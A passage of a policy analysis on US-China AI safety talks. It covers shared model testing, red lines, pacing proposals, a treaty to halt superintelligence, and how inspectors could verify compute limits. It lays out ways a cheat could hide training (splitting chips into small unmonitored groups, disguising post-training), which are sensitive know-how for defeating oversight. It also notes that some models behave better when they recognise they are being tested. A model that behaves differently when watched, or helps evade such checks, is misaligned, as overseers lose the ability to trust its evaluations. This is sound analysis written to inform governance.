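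One example that is safe to share is a method for proving how much computing power a company used to train a model. The company already knows the answer, and the proof doesn't help anyone build a better model. An unsafe example is a test of whether a model can help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Testers need to know which steps matter in making the weapon to judge the model's answers, so sharing the full test could reveal secrets that no government wants to give a rival.

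Some cooperation on evaluations is still possible. Testers can share the software that runs a test without sharing the questions, and Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses UK AISI's software. Testers could also agree on how many attempts a model gets and whether its filters are on. On the Chinese side, Zheng Youde (2026) proposes a similar limit in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*. He wants China and the US to start by identifying risks together and then move on to tests, warnings and emergency response, while excluding model weights, trade secrets and sensitive training data.

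Even verification research carries some risk. A country that helps design a monitoring tool could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

### Dangerous models and red lines

Both governments say they want to keep dangerous AI from non-state groups, and the subject was reportedly on Bessent's agenda in August. CISS suggests it as one of three subjects for the official talks, along with malfunctions and broader risks to society. An agreement could require developers to test whether a model can help with biological weapons or serious hacking before publishing its weights, and to withhold the weights if the results were bad.

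Anyone can check whether a developer has broken a rule against publishing the weights of models that are too dangerous, because publishing is a public act. If Zhipu released such a model, American testers could download it and show within days that it was too dangerous, though by then nobody could withdraw it. The two governments would have to trust each other more about theft, since a company may not know, or may not admit, that someone has stolen its weights. China would give up more than the United States, whose leading developers already keep their best models closed, so Beijing might want something in return, such as access to chips.

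Li Yan, who works at the same institute as Liu, is more open to red lines. In *中美AI博弈*, Li suggests that international rules could limit how fierce the competition gets or draw red lines, and that the two countries could rehearse extreme scenarios together. A line such as "no agent may break into another organisation" is fairly easy to enforce after a break-in, because the victim may complain. A ban on agents that are able to break in is more useful because it applies before any harm, but inspectors would have to test unreleased models inside companies, and some models behave better when they recognise a test.

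### The case for discussing the pace

Just before the September talks, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged Washington to ask Beijing directly whether it would consider slowing AI development. The left-leaning American think tank argues that people need time to keep AI under control, and that competition leaves them little of it. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but it didn't explain how pacing would work.

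On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". The think tank's answer is that the two sides don't have to trust each other as long as both understand the danger. It expects the Communist Party to care about an AI that causes nationwide chaos, since that could threaten the party's rule, and to think that a hurried American laboratory is the likeliest source. It recommends opening with a technical briefing on the attack on Hugging Face and letting the Chinese ask questions. The two governments would then work towards five results:

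1. a line for urgent warnings about AI;
2. a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require a slower pace;
3. a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
4. a declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public;
5. a joint statement by Trump and Xi on the risk of losing control.

The phrase "genuine security threat" comes from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which wanted the talks to separate such threats from mere technological competition. CCTV also demanded that Washington first show that its rules bind American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly done this, because it has restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. That seems generous. The think tank itself complains that Washington's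 licensing scheme for frontier models is secret, so Chinese officials can't judge it.

The proposal to publish safety research would help even if only one country adopted it. If American researchers found a better way to keep agents under control, Chinese developers could build it into their open models, and everyone would be safer. Liu similarly suggests that mature safety tools should become a public good. But the think tank probably goes too far in saying that better alignment gives no lasting competitive advantage. Bucknall and colleagues mention a counterexample, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers like the ones people preferred. This made models both better behaved and much more useful.

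Trump has since ruled out slowing down, but the think tank is right that there is little to lose by asking. An agreement would need more detail, such as an annual limit on the size of training runs or a minimum testing period before a company uses a new model internally. Salib and Goldstein expect Beijing to reject an equal slowdown because it would preserve the American lead. Neither government would accept a limit without a way to check compliance.

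### A treaty to stop superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at MIRI, is the most detailed plan for a halt. They argue that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 10%, and that no government would accept that risk from any other technology. They think developers are not on course to solve alignment in time, so they want a halt until someone does, which could take decades. People more optimistic about alignment will think a halt sacrifices too much, although it would also reduce the danger of misuse and war.

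The draft treaty sets two limits on training, measured in computing operations:

- Training that uses more than 10^24 operations is banned.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model freely.

MIRI's proposed treaty would set strict limits, banning training above a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to put them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban some research, because better methods could make a model more dangerous without more computing power.

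The United States and China would lead the treaty through an executive council, and other countries would join. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries would give the rest of the world a couple of years to catch up. Countries that refused to join would face sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of their dangerous projects, though it would be hard to disrupt a nuclear power's projects.

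They admit that the treaty would end the United States' lead, hold back useful AI, expose some secrets, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also admit that the political will doesn't exist, and suggest building up to the full treaty in stages. Their argument that the treaty would work depends heavily on verification.

### How inspectors would check

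Inspectors would need to confirm that companies use their known data centres as they claim and that nobody has a hidden one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper largely by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, describes six ways to do this, three that rely on technology and three that rely on people. The paper had not gone through formal peer review, and its proposals are based on existing research and 18 interviews with experts rather than on trials.

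The inspectors would begin by counting chips. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, so a register could track each new chip from the factory to a data centre. American suppliers already have to identify the customers of many large data centres abroad, but China would also have to open Huawei's production to inspection. Chips already sold are a bigger problem, because smugglers have relabelled some of them and nobody has a complete list of where the rest are. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records with mandatory reporting, intelligence and short-notice inspections.

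Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can photograph the buildings and power lines, and electricity records can reveal unexplained demand. But 1,000 chips need less than one megawatt and could fit inside an ordinary commercial building.

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what it is doing. A company could claim to be running a chatbot while training a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to find out:

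- Security features inside the chips could keep a record of their work.
- Devices on the cables between chips could intercept the data they exchange and compare it with the company's account.
- Power meters and other sensors could show how hard the chips are working.

If a company declared work that should take 60 megawatts but the meters recorded 90, it would have to account for the other 30. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work on a small set of computers that both countries had secured, and check whether the results matched. If this worked as planned, they could confirm a claim without taking away a copy of the model.

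Some security features are already common in chips, but Baker and colleagues think a determined government could get round all three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. China would also have to trust features in chips that American companies designed. Monitoring devices outside the chips partly avoid this problem of trust and could work with existing hardware. But nobody has yet shown that inspectors could use the signals these devices record to reliably tell a permitted task from a forbidden one disguised as permitted.

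The methods that rely on people are closer to ready. A large AI project needs many engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might report a violation or give an inconsistent answer in an interview. A government could reduce the risk of being caught by choosing loyal staff and keeping the project small. Whistleblowers would also need protection from their own state, particularly in China.

Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept communications or break into computers without the other country's permission. They may find things that inspectors miss. But an agency that finds a hidden data centre may be unable to prove its existence to other countries without exposing a source.

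With today's tools, Washington and Beijing could each be somewhat confident that the other had no enormous secret data centre, but much less confident about how the other was using its known ones.

### How many hidden chips matter?

How the two could check an agreement depends on the limit they want to enforce. Suppose each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and achieves 40% of that during training. Then 100,000 chips do 4 × 10^19 operations a second and would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 1,000 hidden chips, the same run would take a hundred times as long, or about eight years.

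| Number of chips | 10^24 operations (MIRI's ban) | 10^25 (EU presumption of systemic risk) | 10^26 (threshold in China's proposed export controls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |

A stricter treaty bans more of the dangerous training but is harder to check. If the limit were 10^26 operations, inspectors would have years to find 1,000 hidden chips before a training run on them passed it. Under MIRI's treaty, they would have less than a month. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so a project this small might escape them.

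Better algorithms make the check weaker every year, because developers need less computation to reach the same ability. Suppose the amount needed halves every year. Someone with 1,000 hidden chips who waited two and a half years before starting would match today's 10^26 model about four years from now, instead of the eight years it would take with today's algorithms. Negotiators could keep lowering the limit, but then inspectors would have to find even smaller hidden projects. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research too, but researchers can develop ideas without a large data centre, so inspectors would depend mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and spies to enforce that part of the treaty.

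Distributed training spreads the work over many sites. A cheat could divide 1,000 chips into 63 groups of at most 16, the largest size MIRI would leave unmonitored, and connect them over the internet. Each group would use only about 11 kilowatts, too little to attract attention. The slower connections would waste a lot of computing power, but even if the chips ran at only 10% of their top speed instead of 40%, they would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in about four months.

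Post-training, the further training that a developer gives a model after the first and usually largest stage, may be an even bigger gap. It can add dangerous skills, as Zhipu found when it trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks. A cheat could download an open-weight model already trained with 10^25 operations. Training it further with a tenth as many operations would take 1,000 chips about 29 days. A treaty could set a lower limit for post-training, but an inspector watching power meters could find it hard to tell much of this training from a model answering customers' questions, because it consists of the model attempting tasks and learning from the attempts that succeed.

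## Does Beijing want an agreement, and would it keep one?

Beijing seems to want talks with Washington and some protection against AI accidents, but it has shown little interest in slowing AI down. Judging by its record, it would probably keep an agreement if outsiders could see a breach, but would be less reliable about conduct it could hide. When Washington has abandoned promises, it has mostly done so openly, often after an election, which gives Chinese officials their own reasons to doubt it.

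### What Chinese leaders have said

The strongest evidence of concern among China's top leaders is a speech Xi Jinping gave in Shanghai in July 2026. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*).

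Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI. He had raised it with the Politburo in January, but while discussing future technologies in general. She isn't sure he means what Western safety researchers mean. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggests a broader worry about preserving people's judgement and power.

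Other senior officials have said similar things. The July 2026 MIRI memo quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2025 that "reckless competition" between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments." Premier Li Qiang called human control a red line at Davos in January 2024, according to Concordia AI. He repeated the point in Shanghai in 2025, in a speech that Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* found very similar to his speech there the year before.

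The choice of entries in MIRI's memo reflects MIRI's wish for a treaty. The memo quotes Xi on loss of control but leaves out his first recommendation, which was to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to spread AI through the economy and encourage open source. Eleven of the memo's 12 entries are statements or signatures, and the other is the founding of CnAISDA, which has no power over companies. None of the 12 commits the Chinese government to limiting its own frontier models.

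### What has Beijing given up?

A government with no intention of limiting its AI could have made all these statements. A costly signal is better evidence, because it requires a government to give something up, which it would be unlikely to do unless it meant what it said.

Beijing risks little by agreeing to talk. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy for Biden, told ChinaTalk that Beijing was at first unreceptive to discussing AI safety. He said it changed its mind when it realised that the world expected the two strongest countries to lead and that talking had little downside.

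Xi's speech probably has greater consequences for China than that, because Chinese companies and officials look to such speeches for guidance. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium expects the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese developers may publish. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group notes that safety used to come near the bottom of Chinese leaders' remarks on AI. She leaves open whether the change is opportunistic and whether any action will follow.

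So far China has made only small sacrifices for AI safety. Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, but that was the company's decision. The export controls Beijing proposed in October would let it hold back open models, but officials have implied that they would approve open releases automatically. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek signed the companies' 2024 safety pledge but was absent when CnAISDA reissued a slightly expanded version. Officials have also set up a working group on technical standards for AI safety under Zhou Bowen, who heads Shanghai AI Laboratory. The group takes up experts' time, and its standards could later bind developers.

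Part of the explanation may be that Beijing hasn't made up its mind. In September 2025, people involved in TC260's safety framework told Matt Sheehan that extreme risks were on the agenda but that they didn't yet have a view on them. Sheehan also suspects that Chinese officials worry less than Americans about foreign terrorists using AI, because they usually think of the United States as the enemy. Gewirtz disagrees. He can't think of a government that plans more for the worst case, and he thinks Chinese officials were calm about AI and biological weapons because they assumed AI added little to what people could already do. If Sheehan is right, a deal on terrorism will interest Beijing less than one that protects China from American AI.

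### How Beijing answered calls to slow down

Reporters asked the foreign ministry about a slowdown twice after Amodei published his essay in September 2026. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun first complained of fearmongering and called for the "open and inclusive development of AI", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The next day, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said AI's speed made it more important to regulate well and to strengthen safeguards promptly, and that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. He wanted the United Nations to be the main channel.

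Guo neither offered to slow down if others did nor ruled it out. In his essay, Amodei also asked for continued chip restrictions on China, so Beijing was unlikely to welcome it. No American government has offered China an equal slowdown, and Trump opposes one, so nobody knows how Beijing would respond to a serious offer. It would probably ask for a lot in return, because China's economic plans depend on AI, which Xi calls a "new engine of world economic growth".

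### The argument for maximum pressure

Before the May 2026 summit, McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He had worked on arms control with Russia before joining Biden's National Security Council.

McGuire accepts that a terrorist with an AI-designed biological weapon would threaten both countries. But he thinks Beijing is more afraid of falling further behind while it still has a chance to catch up. A limit on frontier models could end that chance, so he expects Beijing to refuse one, or to accept it and cheat. He thinks Chinese officials want talks mainly to get American technology, and points to their complaints in Geneva about export controls.

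He also blames Chinese ideas about arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and some say concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China's leaders have also never experienced anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements on a hotline and on limiting nuclear tests within a year of that crisis.

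McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen its chip controls and hope that China behaves well once it has caught up. It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to do what the missile crisis did. He prefers the third option, which is to close every loophole in the controls and stretch the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He expects that China would then fear American AI enough to value even a modest limit on it. He thinks China would also keep an agreement, because it would expect superior American models to catch any cheating. Until then, he wants talks to cover only safety.

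Critics of this strategy reply that pressure removes China's reason to cooperate. If the controls stay in place whatever China does, Beijing gains no chips by holding back. Salib and Goldstein's plan avoids this problem because Washington would drop its threat in return for a joint slowdown. McGuire instead offers limits on American models as the reward, but he doesn't explain why the United States would accept limits with a 24-month lead when Trump rejects them with a much smaller one.

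Nuclear history doesn't clearly support McGuire's argument. China has refused to join American and Russian talks on limiting arsenals, partly because its own is so much smaller, so being far behind made it less willing to accept limits. Washington and Moscow first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But they signed the partial test ban in 1963, when the United States was well ahead, which fits his argument better.

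He also calls any agreement impossible to verify, which is in tension with his relying on American AI to detect cheating once the American lead is large enough. AI may turn out to be able to do that, but nobody has shown that it can.

Pressure could also lead China to manage without American chips. Graylin and colleagues say the Chinese industry's adaptations to the shortage are increasingly durable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has seen few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 and attributes this to China's efforts to build its own chips, though he told CNBC that China is probably many years behind (TechRadar). If China ever catches up, threatening to withhold American chips will give the US no leverage.

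The American rule of 16 November is a partial test, because it closes one loophole McGuire complains about, remote access to chips abroad. Three days later Xi still told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI risks. So the rule did not stop the two sides from talking, as some critics might have expected it to, but Beijing made no new written concession.

Some kinds of talks are useful even if McGuire is right about Beijing's motives. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange of technical practices that would require no negotiation and in which export controls would not be discussed. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports the view of former American officials that talks would show Washington how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable. American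 officials could learn this even if their Chinese counterparts came only to ask for chips.

### Has China kept comparable promises?

McGuire calls China's record on arms control poor. China's record on a wider set of promises is mixed, and some of those promises resemble an AI agreement much more than others.

The closest precedent is probably the promise Xi and President Obama made in September 2015 that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies. Washington had been preparing sanctions. The security firm FireEye reported a steep fall in break-ins by Chinese groups, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces may also have contributed. By 2018 American officials said that China had broken the promise. That December prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with stealing data from dozens of companies in association with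 the Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusation. There were no inspections, so outsiders relied on security firms and American investigators to judge whether China was complying. An AI agreement would have the same weakness wherever it depended on what a state did secretly with software. The case suggests that a threat can get a promise out of Beijing, but that the effect may wear off within three years.

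China's promise on nuclear tests has lasted far longer. It carried out its 45th test in July 1996, announced a moratorium and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September, but has never ratified the treaty. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, so China accepted a lasting disadvantage in test data, though only after finishing the tests it wanted for its newer warheads. If Beijing treated AI the same way, it might accept a limit once its own models were good enough for its purposes, even if American ones were better.

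A worldwide network of sensors can detect all but very small nuclear explosions, but governments can still disagree about whether a test took place. In February 2026 the State Department accused China of a secret test in June 2020. China denied it, and the organisation that runs the network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test. A ban on very large training runs would be as clear a rule as a test ban, but a training run produces no seismic waves that sensors in other countries could detect.

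Some Chinese companies broke a promise their government had made under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The treaty required China to stop making chemicals such as CFC-11 by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that worldwide emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese factories that used it to make foam. A year later, measurements in South Korea and Japan showed that eastern China was releasing about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before, or 40–60% of the global increase. Chinese authorities inspected factories and shut down illegal production, and by 2019 the emissions had fallen steeply.

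That is encouraging, because Beijing corrected the problem within a couple of years after it was exposed. As in that case, AI regulators would have to control many private companies. But foreign scientists found the gas without China's permission, and officials can close an illegal factory, whereas they can't withdraw a model once it is published.

The gene-edited babies case involved one ambitious scientist, He Jiankui. In November 2018, after a journalist found the registration of his Chinese trial, he announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. No treaty forbade this, and although Chinese guidelines did, they set no penalties. Three years earlier, the Chinese Academy of Sciences had co-hosted a summit whose organisers said such work would be irresponsible for the time being. The government acted firmly after the babies were born. A court sentenced He to three years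 in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. China's rules on frontier AI are at a stage similar to its gene-editing rules before the births, since most of their provisions on catastrophic risks are guidance.

Military hotlines are the nearest parallel to the planned incident channel. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. The two militaries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008, but China declined an American call about its balloon in 2023. That broke no agreement, because neither side had promised to answer every call, but it made the link useless that day. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the top American officer, did reach his Chinese counterpart and assured him that the United States was not about to attack. A book revealed those calls months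 later, and Milley confirmed them to the Senate. Beijing seems to answer when it wants reassurance and refuse when it wants to show anger, and after a serious AI incident it could easily want both.

### Has Washington kept its own?

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is probably the precedent that should worry Beijing most. Iran limited its nuclear programme, and the United States and other countries, including China, lifted sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits, but Trump left the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. The Carnegie Endowment describes an AI bargain, "chips for safety", in which Washington would ease chip controls in return for stronger Chinese commitments on safety. The next president could restore the controls just as quickly, after China had delayed its models or let inspectors into its data centres.

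The United States joined the Paris Agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again when Trump returned. It has behaved much like China on nuclear tests. It stopped testing in 1992 and later signed the test ban treaty, but the Senate voted against ratifying the treaty in 1999. In October 2025 Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons again, though his energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

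American rules on AI have been no more stable. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, and the accord he signed with AI companies in September 2026 is voluntary. He told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" and that he opposed anything to "control or stifle" it, according to VOA. No federal law requires American companies to test frontier models, so a Chinese official could reasonably ask how Washington would keep an international promise to test them.

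The United States keeps some agreements better than others. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously in 1988, and presidents of both parties have kept the country in it. The treaty had legal force at home, and American chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned gases. An AI agreement based only on a president's promise would have neither advantage.

Chinese analysts have ample grounds for their doubts. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that many senior American officials change every four years, which can undo cooperation even when leaders want it. At Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times), but Trump has to leave office in January 2029. The Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo told Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US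 relations*, 2026) that the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. That reassurance doesn't extend to Trump's successor.

They also suspect that Washington uses safety as an excuse. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a Chinese state media article that accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) reports that the People's Daily, the party newspaper, welcomed cooperation in June but attached conditions. American conduct during trade talks has also given them reason for distrust. In September 2025, two weeks after a round of negotiations in Madrid, the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to many subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It suspended the rule only after China had tightened its controls on rare earths.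 A Chinese official could conclude from this what McGuire concludes about Beijing, that pressure works better than trust. Still, Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* found that Chinese experts were cautiously optimistic about the AI dialogue when the leaders announced it in May.

American negotiators therefore mainly need ways to detect hidden violations, while their Chinese counterparts need a deal in which they never give up much more than they have received, so that a new American president can't walk away with the gains. Small steps that both sides take at the same time would help with both problems.

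### Which acts would be convincing?

These acts would say more about each government's intentions than another speech:

| Government | Act | What it would give up | How others could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Stops a leading developer from publishing weights after a failed test for hacking or biology | Foreign users and influence | The weights don't appear, and the regulator gives the reason |
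| China | Requires such tests by law before any release | Some of its developers' speed | A published standard and penalties for ignoring it |
| China | Warns Washington of an AI incident before the press reports it | Secrecy and some prestige | American investigators compare the warning with their own evidence |
| United States | Passes a federal law on testing and incident reports | Some of its developers' speed | The text of the law and its enforcement |
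| United States | Eases a named chip control once China meets a stated condition | Part of its lead | Export licences and deliveries |
| United States | Puts an agreement to the Senate | A president's freedom to leave it quietly | The vote |

Safety restrictions are less convincing than they look when they apply only to foreigners. If Beijing kept a model's weights from foreigners but let any Chinese company download them, it would mainly be protecting its technology. Likewise, Washington gives up little for safety when it cites safety to restrict Chinese developers' chips but leaves its own developers alone. The American restrictions on releases by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 are among the better signals either country has sent because they apply at home, although secrecy weakens them.

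There are also easier tests in the next few months. One is whether either government confirms that the exchange on AI due in November took place. Another is whether officials keep discussing AI if the trade truce lapses in January. Continued talks would be a fairly good sign, because each side would then have a reason to punish the other by staying away.
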